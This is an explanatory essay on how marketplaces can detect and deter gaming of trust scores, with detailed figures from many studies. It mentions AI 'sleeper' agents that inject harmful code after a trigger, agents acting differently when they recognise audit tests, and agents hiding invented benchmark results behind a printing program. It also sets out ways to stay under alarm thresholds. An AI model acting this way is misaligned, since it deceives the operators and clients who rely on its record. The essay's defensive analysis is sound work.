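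Real data on sudden changes come from social networks. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a program that looks for hijacked accounts on Twitter and Facebook. COMPA learns an account's habits from its past messages, including the hour, the language, the app used to post, the websites linked to and the people mentioned. It rates how unusual each new message is, without using a trust score.

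In April 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false story about an explosion at the White House, and the US stock market briefly lost $136 billion in value. The agency normally posted through a program called SocialFlow and included a link. The false message came from Twitter's own website and had no link, so COMPA flagged it.

COMPA also flagged three other famous hijackings, but Egele and colleagues had set its alarm threshold so that it would catch all four. These detections show that the messages were unusual, but not how many new attacks COMPA would catch. The restaurant chain Chipotle provided a better test when it faked a hijacking of its own account for publicity. COMPA correctly found nothing seriously out of character in the twelve messages.

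Companies' accounts were mostly predictable. Of 78 popular accounts, 28 had no unusual messages among their latest 100. The *Guardian*'s account had 47, probably because several people with different habits and apps posted from it. Among randomly chosen Twitter users, COMPA flagged 4% of messages, which Egele and colleagues considered far too many for practical use. People try new apps and topics, and COMPA can't distinguish these changes from a hijacking.

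For ordinary accounts, COMPA therefore grouped similar messages from different accounts and raised an alarm only if enough messages in a group were out of character for their senders. The threshold was more than 77% of messages in a group of ten, but only 10% in a group of 150. Grouping helps because people usually change their habits at different times, whereas a hijacker often sends nearly the same text from many accounts at once. In three months of Twitter data from 2011, COMPA flagged 343,229 accounts by grouping similar texts, and the researchers judged 3.6% of those flags to be mistakes.

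A marketplace for AI agents could look for groups in the same way, but many of its agents may run on the same model. One faulty update could make hundreds of honest agents decline on the same day. Egele and colleagues had a similar problem with apps such as Nike+, which post standard messages on behalf of their users, and had to exempt the popular apps.

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a trust score on teams of AI agents that write software together. Some agents were "sleepers", which worked normally until a trigger appeared and then sent harmful instructions or code to the others. A small language model screened each instruction and passed doubtful ones to a jury of other agents. The verdict changed the sender's beta score, and a bad verdict counted far more than a good one. When an agent's score fell below 0.3, the system disconnected it and replaced it with a copy that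 had a clean memory.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Disconnect an agent at the first bad verdict | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

These are averages over four software frameworks and five language models. An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7% of the attacks. The abstract's figure for DynaTrust's improvement over AgentShield, 41.7%, doesn't match these averages. When Li and colleagues removed the trust history but kept the screening and the jury, the system blocked fewer attacks in every combination of framework and model, and it wrongly flagged more harmless tasks.

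The attacks were simulated, and all the models predate 2026, so a more capable sleeper might hide better. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that malicious agents could protect each other if they dominated a jury.

DynaTrust's tolerance for isolated mistakes also makes it slow to disconnect an agent. In one 100-turn run, the sleeper's score dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34 but didn't fall below 0.3 until turn 69. The screening could still block individual instructions in the meantime. A velocity alarm could have prompted a closer look at the agent as early as turn 7, long before there was enough evidence to disconnect it.

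### Fast rises

The best evidence on bought growth comes from Taobao, a Chinese marketplace where a seller gets one reputation point for each completed sale with a good rating. For *E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (2015), Xu, Liu and colleagues infiltrated five websites where Taobao sellers hired people to make fake purchases. The fake customers paid and left top ratings, but the sellers shipped at most an empty package. Over two months in 2014, the researchers saw more than 11,000 sellers offer about 219,000 of these jobs.

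They identified 4,109 of the sellers on Taobao and compared them with 4,000 randomly chosen sellers with shops of similar age and type. Among clothing shops less than two years old, the median seller who used the websites gained between 22 and 30 points in four weeks, depending on the shop's age, while the median ordinary seller gained none. In the fastest-growing quarter of each group, sellers who used the websites gained at least 50 to 82 points and ordinary sellers gained at least 5 to 8.

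Even so, Taobao penalised only 89 of the 4,109 sellers, or 2.2%. The difference in growth is large, but an alarm based on it could still flag many honest sellers. Taobao had about 8.5 million sellers, so if 1% of them honestly gained 22 points in a month, an alarm set at that level would flag 85,000 honest shops along with roughly half of the 11,000 sellers in the study.

Some rises in score are much harder to explain innocently. One of the websites began offering to take control of a seller's shop and add 251 points for $96 or 1,001 points for $384. The researchers identified twelve of its customers, and each had gained one of these exact amounts within a single day. Velocity would have been an excellent signal here, but Taobao seems to have punished only two of the twelve. Seven to ten days after they used the service, it reset their scores to zero.

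A score can also rise because an attack has started. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated EigenTrust on a marketplace of 100 members, including ten attackers. The attackers behaved honestly for the first 50 transactions and then followed one of six strategies.

| What the attackers do | Their average score once the attack begins |
|---|---|
| Sell bad goods and give honest sellers bad ratings, each acting alone | Falls steadily |
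| Do the same, but also praise each other | Jumps, then declines |
| Praise each other and sell good goods half the time | Jumps and stays high |
| Praise each other and split the work: half sell bad goods, while the others sell good ones but give honest sellers bad ratings | Jumps and stays high |
| Praise each other and mix good and bad in both their goods and their ratings | Jumps, then swings up and down |
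| Praise each other and split the work, but sometimes rate honestly | Jumps, then swings up and down |

In five of the six strategies, the attackers' scores rose when they started cheating, because they also started praising each other. An alarm that responds only to falling scores would detect the lone attackers quickly and the simplest group late, and would never detect the two groups whose scores stayed high. An alarm for fast rises might detect those two groups, but only around the time of the jump, because a score that stays high has no velocity.

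Suzuki and colleagues plotted averages for the attackers as a group and didn't test an alarm. So their results show which way scores tend to move in each attack, but not how reliably an operator could pick out one attacker.

### Oscillation

Suzuki and colleagues attribute the swings to the attackers' occasional bad ratings of honest members, which change everyone's relative standing under EigenTrust. They suggest looking for members whose scores vary more than a normal user's, but do not test this.

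Honest agents' scores also vary, and by different amounts. Under a moving average that gives each new outcome a weight of 0.1, the score of an agent that succeeds at 98% of its tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The figure is about 0.09 for an honest agent that succeeds at 80%, perhaps because it takes harder work. An alarm calibrated to the first agent would repeatedly flag the second, so the alarm has to allow for each agent's normal failure rate, as it does with falls.

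Unusually small swings can be suspicious too. The cheat in an earlier example fails exactly every twelfth task so that its score never drops below 0.90. With a weight of 0.02, its score has a standard deviation of only about 0.005, compared with about 0.028 for an honest agent that fails one task in twelve at random.

Detectors built to catch a lasting fall don't help much with oscillation. In Parhizkar and colleagues' simulation, the Page-Hinkley version had the same failure rate as the plain beta score when agents switched randomly between good and bad behavior, because the periods of bad behavior were too short to trigger it.

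### Why most alarms are false

Compromised agents are usually rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose attackers compromise ten of a marketplace's 10,000 agents in a month. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A flagged agent therefore has only about an 8% chance of being compromised.

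The same detector's alarms would be much more reliable during a wave of attacks. If attackers compromised 500 of the 10,000 agents, the detector would raise 450 true alarms and 95 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common compromise is, which the operator may not know.

The period the 1% covers also matters. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest agents each day rather than each month, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 26% of honest agents (around 2,600) at least once in 30 days.

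COMPA's 4% error rate illustrates the problem. Egele and colleagues collected about 15 million tweets a day, so flagging 4% of them would have produced about 600,000 alarms daily.

DynaTrust's false-alarm rate looks low partly because attacks were common in the test, with one for every five harmless tasks. If we take the 92.4% of attacks it blocked as its detection rate, about 89% of its flags would be correct at that ratio. If only one in every thousand tasks were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, 4% of its flags would be correct.

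An operator can use a second check to make it more likely that an alarm is true. If the check has the same error rates as the detector and its errors are independent, the marketplace's roughly 109 alarms fall to about eight true ones and one false one. But two alarms based on the same client reports aren't independent, because a run of bad luck would set off both. A change in the agent's working hours or software is better supporting evidence, since harder tasks alone wouldn't cause it.

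### Harm that velocity misses

An agent can avoid a velocity alarm by getting worse slowly. If its score falls by 0.001 a day, it loses only 0.007 a week, too little to trigger an alarm set at 0.02 a week. After 90 days, a score of 0.99 has fallen to 0.90.

A cumulative detector can catch this. Each day it could take the fall in the score, subtract an allowance of 0.0005 for ordinary variation, and add the result to a running total, raising an alarm when the total reaches 0.02. The agent's total would grow by 0.0005 a day and trigger the alarm on day 40, when its score is 0.95. An agent that loses 0.0004 a day would stay within the allowance, but it would need 225 days to fall to 0.90.

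To detect a slow decline in a trust score, the operator has to measure it against a fixed starting point. If the operator keeps recalculating the baseline from recent weeks, the baseline falls along with the score. Slow declines are also harder to interpret, because clients' tasks may have become more difficult over the same months.

An agent that builds a steady record and then does one very harmful thing shows no velocity beforehand. An attack of this kind nearly caused a disaster through XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan made useful changes to the program for more than two years. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 added a backdoor that would let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected computers. Andres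 Freund, a software developer, discovered it in late March after noticing that remote logins were using too much computing power.

Nobody calculated a trust score for Jia Tan, but if each accepted change had counted as a success, the score would have been high and steady for a long time before the attack. The version with the backdoor would also have counted as a success for about a month, because people accepted it. The score would have fallen only after Freund discovered the backdoor, too late to serve as a warning.

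Halborn, a company that sells security advice to blockchain businesses, expects similar "long-con" attacks from AI agents that control money, but gives no examples. It argues that detection comes too late because nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain. The argument is strong for a single large theft, but a theft that takes a hundred small payments leaves time for detection. Halborn's own list of defences includes monitoring agents for sudden changes in behaviour.

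Harm that nobody reports doesn't lower the score, as with the phone seller's undetected lies. For example, an agent could do its clients' bookkeeping well but secretly copy the customer lists of one client in five. If one victim in fifty finds out and complains, only 0.4% of the agent's reports will be bad. An honest agent that fails one task in fifty would have 2% bad reports, five times as many. A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because the dishonest agent's record looks better than the honest agent's.

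### Attacks on the alarm itself

Rivals can use bad-mouthing to set off an alarm. The CUSUM detector from the earlier example raises one after four failures in a row, so four false reports are enough. At the fees measured on the Base network, filing them in the ERC-8004 registry would cost about one cent. Lowering the marketplace agent's beta score to 0.90 takes ten false reports, so adding the faster detector makes this attack cheaper. If the marketplace suspends every agent that triggers an alarm, a competitor could cheaply keep an honest agent out of work.

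Sellers already complain of similar abuse. In *Bonik Somiti* (2026), a study of informal online selling in Bangladesh, 36 sellers reported that buyers had manipulated their reputations, for example with false reports or coordinated attacks. Thirteen sellers also described damage that began with a misunderstanding. One told a buyer that the products came from outside Dhaka, and the buyer thought this meant abroad and became abusive. The seller's page then reached far fewer people. These are the sellers' own accounts, and some of the buyers may have had good reasons to complain.

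The operator should check who filed the reports before acting on an alarm. A fall in the score caused entirely by new accounts with no other history is weaker evidence than one caused by complaints from several long-standing clients.

An alarm threshold can also become a target. An agent that knows the limit is 0.02 a week can let its score fall by 0.019 a week, going from 0.99 to 0.90 in less than five weeks. It can also fail every thirteenth task indefinitely without triggering the CUSUM detector, because twelve successes cancel out each failure.

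Keeping a threshold secret is as weak a defence as keeping a formula secret. Taobao didn't publish its rules for detecting fake sales, but according to Xu and colleagues, people learned many of them from the penalties it imposed. The websites that arranged fake purchases limited each customer account to fewer than six a day. In more than half of the jobs, the fake customer had to wait two to four days before confirming delivery, to match normal shipping times. In most, they also had to act like a real shopper, for example by looking at other shops first or chatting with the seller.

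Copying an individual's habits takes more work than staying below a general limit. Egele and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacker could evade COMPA by posting in the victim's usual way, but the hijacker would first have to study each victim's past messages. An AI agent could probably do much of that with little effort today.

### What an alarm can justify

An alarm that is right 8% of the time can justify a check. The operator can ask the principal whether it has changed the agent's model or instructions, give the agent a task with a known answer, and examine the recent reports. If each check costs $20, checking all 109 alarms costs about $2,180, or $242 for each compromised agent among them. That is a good price when a single task can be worth $5,000, if the checks usually find the problem.

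A temporary limit makes sense during the check, especially if the agent can make irreversible payments. The operator might restrict the agent to $50 tasks for a day. An honest agent would lose some income but keep working, and a dishonest one couldn't steal much. After an unusually fast rise in trust score, the operator can just postpone the next increase in the agent's limits, so an honest agent loses nothing it already had.

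Suspension needs stronger evidence because it costs honest agents much more. If each agent earns a profit of $500 a week, a one-week suspension of everyone who triggers the alarm costs the 100 honest agents among them $50,000. It prevents $45,000 in losses if each of the nine compromised agents would have taken one $5,000 payment that week, and far more if each would have taken several. Even when suspension prevents more losses than it causes, honest agents lose income while most of the benefit goes to clients.

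A short suspension is easier to justify when the agent has failed a check or when independent kinds of evidence agree. Suspending an agent before the check may also be reasonable if it could do severe damage in the meantime. In the DynaTrust test, disconnecting agents at the first bad verdict, rather than waiting for further evidence, raised the share of attacks blocked by only 2.4 percentage points and lowered the share of harmless tasks the teams completed by 18.4 points.

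An alarm alone can't justify permanently excluding an agent or taking its stake, because it doesn't show intent and may come from a fault that the principal can fix. The Page-Hinkley version did significantly worse than the forgetting method in only one case, because it excluded agents that later recovered. But the operator should find the cause before restoring an agent. A copy with a clean memory, as in DynaTrust, will work properly if an attacker corrupted the old memory, but it will still have any fault in the model itself.

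## Other measures against gaming and what they cost

Alarms detect cheating after it has started. Operators can also make cheating less rewarding from the start by changing the scoring formula, the privileges that a score brings, or the evidence that counts toward it. Most of these measures also disadvantage honest agents, who make mistakes, start out unknown and meet unfair clients too.

### Faster loss than gain

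The usual answer to an agent that cheats at a steady rate is to make a failure cost more trust than a success restores. Suppose each good outcome closes a share u of the gap between the score S and 1, and each bad outcome removes a share d of the score. If a share g of outcomes is good and a share b is bad, the score settles where the average gain equals the average loss:

g·u·(1 − S) = b·d·S

Solving for S gives

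S = gu / (gu + bd)

The table uses u = 0.02 and d = 0.2.

| Share of tasks failed | Mean score, moving average | Mean score, faster loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.47 |

The cheat that failed every twelfth task and kept its score above 0.90 would now hover around 0.5. But the rule gives the operator no new information about an agent's long-run failure rate, since anyone can convert one column into the other. It changes how much each failure lowers a score, for honest agents as well as cheats. To average more than 0.90, an agent has to fail fewer than one task in 91. A single failure takes a score of 0.91 down to 0.73, and the agent then needs 50 successes in a row to get back above 0.90. An operator that adopts the rule and keeps its old threshold will lock out most of its honest agents.

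Agents can adapt by bunching their failures. Each failure removes a share of the remaining score, so the first failure lowers a score of 0.91 by 0.18, while the tenth in a row lowers it by only 0.02. A principal who plans to cheat anyway therefore does best to do it all at once, which is the build-then-exploit strategy.

Heavy penalties also let rivals lower an agent's score. In Sharif's payment draft, one failed identity check cancels the points from twenty successful payments, and the bonus can range from +30 to −30. An agent whose components average 60 and whose bonus is full has a score of 90. If a stranger claimed to be this agent and failed the check six times, the agent's score would drop to 30 and its limit per payment would drop from $50,000 to $10. The real agent would need 120 successful payments to restore the bonus. An operator can avoid this by ignoring failures that the agent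 didn't cause, if it can tell which those are.

### Penalties that grow with the stakes

The vehicle trust system *IPEK* bases how much trust a vehicle gains or loses on the event it reports. It is designed to counter a vehicle that builds trust by reporting potholes honestly and then lies about an accident outside a school. Each event has a severity rating and a location rating, both between 0 and 1. When both are 0.2, a correct report closes 3% of the gap to full trust and a false one removes 5.4% of the vehicle's trust. When both are 0.9, a correct report closes 13.5% of the gap and a false one removes 66.8% of the vehicle's trust.

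If a vehicle with a trust score of 0.8 lies once about a critical event, its score drops to 0.27. To recover, it needs 43 correct reports about trivial events or nine about critical ones. The liar would rather not report critical events honestly, since those are the ones it wants to lie about.

Honest vehicles sometimes misjudge what they see, especially from a distance. The system reduces the penalty by up to 36% when both the reporter and the vehicle judging it were far from the event. If 5% of an honest vehicle's reports look wrong to others, its trust drifts toward 0.79 on critical events and 0.91 on trivial ones, even without that reduction.

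In a simulation of 150 vehicles, up to a quarter of them dishonest, *IPEK* wrongly excluded 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. A beta score without forgetting wrongly excluded 7.8% to 49.7%. Some of *IPEK*'s advantage comes from the test setup, which chose each method's exclusion threshold for one attack and kept it for the other seven. Against attackers who lied at every opportunity, the two methods ranked liars below honest vehicles about equally well, but the beta score's threshold no longer suited its scores.

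*IPEK* was also slower, taking an average of 178 to 445 seconds to exclude an attacker, against 126 to 207 for the beta score. Both methods waited for three bad rounds in a row before excluding anyone. In one test, cutting the wait to one round reduced *IPEK*'s delay from 251 to 137 seconds but raised its wrongful exclusions from 7.8% to 21.4%.

The system was also tested with one part removed at a time, and the results show that the penalties shouldn't get all the credit. Scaling them by importance helped against vehicles that lied about severe events but made results slightly worse against vehicles that lied on a fixed schedule. The most important part was a check on raters, which reduces the influence of any vehicle whose ratings repeatedly differ from the median of the other witnesses. Without it, the system wrongly excluded 43% of honest vehicles in the main test. None of these variants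 removed the faster loss of trust, so they don't show how much it contributed.

The check on raters needs an honest majority among the witnesses. When dishonest vehicles praised each other and made up more than about a third of all vehicles, the system started to exclude honest vehicles and keep dishonest ones. When 40% of vehicles were attackers, it excluded between 68% and 100% of the honest ones.

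### Weighting by transaction value

In a marketplace, the price of a task can stand in for its importance. The effectiveness of weighting by value depends on how steeply the weights rise with price. The table compares the earlier cheat, which delivered 95 tasks at $5 but none of its five at $5,000, with an honest agent that had the same tasks and failed only one of the $5,000 tasks.

| Weight of a $5,000 task compared with a $5 task | Cheat's beta score | Honest agent's beta score |
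|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 4 times | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 times (full value) | 0.02 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.90, equal weights admit both agents and full weights exclude both. Only the weights in the middle row admit the honest agent and exclude the cheat, but the cheat could get back above 0.90 with just 94 more small tasks. Under full weights it would need about 45,000. However, full weights also make the honest agent's score depend almost entirely on five tasks, so one piece of bad luck is enough to put it below the threshold.

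Value weighting also makes a large fake sale attractive. If a principal can pay itself $5,000 through a second account, that one sale counts as much as a thousand small jobs.

### Slower promotion

Sharif's draft limits how quickly an agent with a better score can gain access to more money. An agent must spend at least 7 days in the $10 tier before it can enter the $100 tier, then 14 days before the $1,000 tier and 30 days before the $50,000 tier. The waits are meant to counter build-then-exploit attacks, which Sharif calls trust farming.

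The waiting periods add up to 51 days, and Sharif accepts that a patient attacker could reach the top in about two months. Waiting takes little effort for software, and a principal can start a hundred agents on the same day and have them all mature together. Sharif therefore also caps the total that one developer's agents can spend in a day, which works only if the operator can tell developers apart.

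Another rule flags any payment of more than five times the agent's average so far. An agent can get around this by increasing its payments gradually, because every large payment raises the average. If its first 60 payments averaged $1,000, it could reach a single payment of $50,000 in about fifty more, each just within the limit.

An honest agent that could earn an extra $500 a week in the top tier loses about $3,600 by waiting 51 days. A dishonest agent loses the same amount, which is small compared with the $200,000 it may then spend in a day, so the wait does little to deter a large fraud. Its main benefit is that complaints about the agent's earlier work have time to arrive.

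### Reports tied to payments

An operator can refuse any report from someone who hasn't paid the agent. This prevents ballot stuffing by accounts that never dealt with the agent. It doesn't stop sellers from refunding the buyer, as they did on Amazon, or from buying their own services.

An agent that buys from itself loses only the marketplace's commission. In the earlier example of ballot stuffing, an agent needed 59 false reports to pass 0.90. On Base, where ERC-8004 accepts reports without payment, those would cost about 16 cents. On a marketplace that takes a 10% commission and requires a $5 purchase for each report, they would cost $29.50. That is almost 200 times as much, but still too little to make the system secure.

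Payment checks and value weighting work better together. If a $5,000 sale counts as much as a thousand $5 sales, faking it costs $500 in commission, which is again 50 cents for each $5 of record. A principal then no longer saves money by faking one big sale instead of many small ones. Without a commission, the principal gets the whole sum back and the protection disappears.

Verified payments also make bad-mouthing dearer. A rival that wants to file ten false complaints has to buy ten tasks first.

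Under this rule, even honest agents can't earn reports if they work for free or if their clients pay in ways the operator doesn't recognise. On Base, accepting only reviewers who had paid through x402 would have removed nearly all the feedback, including any that was honest. Clients also lose some privacy, since a public report linked to a payment can reveal a company's suppliers and what it pays them.

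### Stakes

A stake can deter even a principal who no longer cares about the score, but only if the operator can prove the cheating. For such a principal, honesty pays if

stake × chance of proof > gain from cheating

On a $5,000 task with an honest profit of $500, someone who takes the money and does nothing gains an extra $4,500. If the operator can prove half of such cases, it must require a stake of more than $9,000 to deter them.

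The principal can get around this by taking ten such tasks at once, so that a single stake has to cover a gain of $45,000. An operator can prevent this by requiring a deposit for each open task, or by holding the client's payment until the work arrives. The principal can also deliver work that is worthless but passes as an honest failure, which lowers the chance that anyone can prove it cheated.

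Somebody has to judge the claims, and the operator has to decide who gets the forfeited stake. Paying it to the client who complained gives clients a reason to invent complaints, but if nobody receives it, real victims get nothing. Wrong verdicts also cost honest agents money. If an honest agent fails one task in fifty and the operator mistakes a tenth of those failures for fraud, the agent loses an average of $18 per task with a $9,000 stake, on top of the cost of locking up the deposit.

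### Random audits

Clients can't report what they don't notice. An operator can inspect a random sample of finished work itself. Let G be the gain from cheating on a task, a the probability of an audit, and P the penalty for an agent that the audit catches. Cheating brings G and costs aP on average, so honesty pays if

a × P > G

For the $5,000 task, G is $4,500.

| Share of tasks audited | Penalty needed |
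|---|---|
| 1% | more than $450,000 |
| 5% | more than $90,000 |
| 25% | more than $18,000 |
| 50% | more than $9,000 |

A penalty deters only up to the amount the operator can collect, which limits how much the operator can save by combining rare audits with enormous penalties. A principal with a $20,000 stake and no other assets within reach can't lose more than $20,000, even if the contract sets a larger penalty. To deter that principal from gaming, the operator has to audit more than 22.5% of the principal's tasks.

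Auditors also make mistakes. If an audit catches a cheat with probability c and wrongly convicts an honest agent with probability f, the condition becomes

a × (c − f) × P > G

With 25% of tasks audited, a $20,000 penalty, c = 0.95 and f = 0.01, the left side is $4,700, just enough. Wrongful convictions then cost an honest agent an average of $50 per task, a tenth of its profit.

Auditing 5% of tasks with a penalty of $100,000 would leave both of these figures unchanged. If each audit costs $200, the operator's bill would fall from $50 to $10 a task. But the honest agents' losses would be concentrated on fewer of them. Wrongful fines would drop from one in 400 honest tasks to one in 2,000, while each fine would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. A fine that large might put a one-person business out of business, though a large company could absorb it.

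Patanè (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints*, uses random audits on the party that publishes the numbers. In this model, a network operator shares computing capacity among several service providers and announces each day how much value each of them adds. Only the operator has the data to calculate this, so it could lie. The audits give it a reason to tell the truth each day, if someone can verify the payments and enforce the penalty. Issuers of trust scores could be in a similar position, since they too may be the only ones with access to the data behind a score.

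If an operator audits an agent by planting artificial tasks, and the agent recognises them, the audit may measure only how the agent behaves when tested. AI agents have already shown an interest in how their tests work. Auditing real tasks after the agent has finished them avoids this problem, but it won't reveal harm outside the finished work, such as the bookkeeping agent's copying of customer lists.

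### Paying raters for the truth

Raters also need a reason to be honest, and an operator often has nothing to check their ratings against. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed solving this with peer prediction, in which the operator pays each rater according to how well their report predicts what another rater will say about the same agent.

Suppose half of all agents are good and succeed at 90% of tasks, while the other half are poor and succeed at 40%. A client whose task succeeded should think the agent is probably good, and that the next client has a 75% chance of success. A client whose task failed should put that chance at 47%. The operator turns each report into the matching forecast and pays

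$10 × (1 − (x − forecast)²)

where x is 1 if the other rater reports a success and 0 if they report a failure.

If the other rater is honest, a client whose task succeeded can expect $8.11 for reporting it truthfully and $7.35 for lying. A client whose task failed can expect $7.51 for the truth and $6.75 for a lie. Honesty earns the client about 76 cents more in both cases, and the operator doesn't need to know whether the task succeeded.

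Because the payment rewards agreement, raters can earn more by colluding than by reporting honestly. If they all agree to report success every time, each gets $9.36, while honest raters average $7.90. Someone who controls many Sybil identities can do this without persuading anyone. A principal who wants a single false report can offer a rater more than 76 cents for it.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a method for scoring raters that compares their reports across several tasks and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A rater who always reports success then earns nothing extra. Raters can still collude by agreeing on a pattern that varies from task to task, such as praising only even-numbered tasks.

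The forecasts are also only as accurate as the operator's estimates of how agents behave. A client who discovers a rare hidden fault may be sure that the other rater missed it. This client earns more by reporting success, although other clients most need an honest report in such cases.

### Secret and rotating measures

Agents can often work out secret measures eventually, as Taobao's sellers did. Secrecy is therefore most useful in the first few months after a change, before agents have learned from their results.

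Secrecy also has to keep out the people who would gain from gaming the score. Sharif's draft hides the five components of a score from the public, so that an attacker can't find the weakest one and work on it. But the agent's owner can still see them and has a lot to gain from raising the score, whereas an outsider usually has nothing to gain.

If the operator won't say what it measured, honest agents can't find out what they did wrong or show that a low score is a mistake. A right of appeal is then of little use to an agent whose income depends on the score.

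Changing the measures at random is a compromise, because an operator can publish the full list and later reveal which items counted. *RIP-309*, a proposal for the Rustchain blockchain, works this way. Every ten minutes, the network derives a random number from its latest block. That number selects four of six hardware checks and five of ten measures of behaviour, sets how much of an agent's history counts (between 6 and 168 hours), and determines when agents face surprise challenges. Anyone can verify the selection afterwards.

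According to its web page, 18 AI agents designed the proposal in 48 hours. The page lists a reward for the hardware checks, finished specifications for two other parts, and a draft for the last. It reports no tests, so the claim that agents gain nothing from gaming once the measures change rests only on an incomplete argument.

On average, half of the behaviour measures that count in one period count again in the next. An agent that fakes one of them benefits half the time, so its long-run reward is the same as if all ten always counted at half weight. Counting only some of the hardware checks is worse, because it makes faking easier even though the network runs all six anyway. An agent that can fake five of the six and has to pass every check that counts passes in one period out of three, but would never pass if all six counted.

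Rotation makes more sense when measuring is expensive, as with audits, because the operator can't measure everything. Rotation also makes scores fluctuate. An honest agent that scores 1.0 on five measures and 0.8 on the other five has an average of 0.90, but its published score would range from 0.80 to 1.00 and would be below 0.90 in half of all periods, even if its conduct never changed. An alarm based on trust velocity would be nearly useless on such a score.

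### Separate scores and minimum standards

With a single overall score, an agent can make up for a weakness with an unrelated strength. One remedy is to keep a separate score for each kind of task. This counters easy-task selection, which gave agent A a higher overall score than the better agent B in the earlier example. On hard tasks alone, A's beta score would be 0.58 and B's 0.79, so clients with hard tasks would correctly choose B.

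Scoring each category separately leaves less evidence behind each score. On easy tasks, A would still score 0.97 and B 0.95, because B has done only 20 of them. An agent that has completed 100 tasks without a failure has a beta score of 0.99. If those tasks fall evenly into 20 categories, it has five successes and a score of 0.86 in each, so it can't pass a threshold of 0.90 in any of them. The operator could let evidence from related categories count a little. That helps honest specialists move into new work, but it also lets a dishonest agent use praise from easy work to raise its score for valuable work. Principals will also try to have their easy tasks classified as hard.

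A reputation system can also require a minimum score on every component. Under Sharif's plain average, an agent with zero for code verification and full marks for the other four components gets 80, enough for the $50,000 tier after the waiting period. Hood's advice to let a bad result on provenance or attestation dominate the total would prevent this. If the score were the lowest component, the same agent would get zero.

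Each additional minimum standard raises the chance that an honest agent is wrongly failed. If an agent has to pass four independent checks and each wrongly fails 5% of honest agents, about 19% of honest agents will fail at least one.

### Re-checking how a score was earned

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied a minimum standard of this kind to AI systems' test results. They took results that a benchmark had recorded as passes and checked whether the benchmark's own grading program gave the same grade when run again, whether the answer came from work the agent actually did, whether the agent's final report was true, and whether the result held up over five runs.

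On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four requirements. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, 76 of 180 passes did. Systems failed for different reasons. On Agents' Last Exam, 12 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 passes failed the check on where the answer came from, while only three of Claude Opus 5's 20 did.

Not all of the other 65 passes on Agents' Last Exam involved cheating. An agent that honestly succeeds 80% of the time has about a one in three chance of getting the same result five times in a row. On Terminal-Bench, inconsistent results were the most common reason for rejection. Results that the researchers couldn't re-grade also counted as failures. The figure therefore shows how few passes had solid support, not how many were dishonest.

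To test the check on where answers came from, the researchers reviewed all 63 accusations against two of the systems by hand and agreed with every one. They also planted correct answers in work that had passed the check, to see what it missed. It flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written out. An agent can therefore hide an invented result by writing a short program that prints it.

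Re-checking needs a saved record of the agent's work and a grading program that can run again. Five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, and the verdict is still uncertain. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated one model's runs in two separate rounds, 25% of its results were unstable in one round and 46% in the other, which used a random sample of the same tasks. A marketplace could use this method on test tasks, but it can't ask an agent to send the same payment five times.

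### Comparing defences under attack

Designers usually test a defence against the attack they had in mind. Two studies instead gave several trust models the same set of attacks.

Kerr and Cohen's *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (2009) dealt with sellers who took the money and shipped nothing, which buyers discovered only after a delay. Some sellers cheated many buyers before the bad reports arrived. Others built a record on small sales and cheated on large ones, opened new accounts, exploited buyers who were new to the market, or cheated everyone just before leaving. Zhang's *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2012) reports that sellers who combined these methods defeated every model Kerr and Cohen tried.

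Zhang's own study, an undergraduate project, simulated a small market with dishonest raters. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, compete for half of the trade. Of the 20 buyers, 6 are accomplices who file false ratings for the dishonest seller in the ordinary attacks, and 14 are in the "Sybil" versions. A result near 1 means honest buyers nearly always chose the honest seller, and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one.

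| Model | Constant lying | Honest at first, then lying | New account every day | Sybil: constant | Sybil: honest at first | Sybil: new accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score with majority filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
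| Personalized, then majority filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Majority filter, then Personalized | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.58 |

(Values can slightly exceed 1 because the number of sales varied at random.)

The majority filter discards ratings that differ from most of the others. iCLUB groups raters with similar views and relies on those who agree with the buyer's own experience. TRAVOS and Personalized keep all the ratings but give less weight to raters who have been unreliable. None of the four withstood all six attacks. The majority filter did worst because it discards honest ratings once they are in the minority.

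Combining Personalized with the majority filter helped a great deal, but only when Personalized ran first. It removed the raters it classified as untrustworthy, which left an honest majority for the filter. When the filter ran first, it threw out many of the honest ratings before Personalized could use them.

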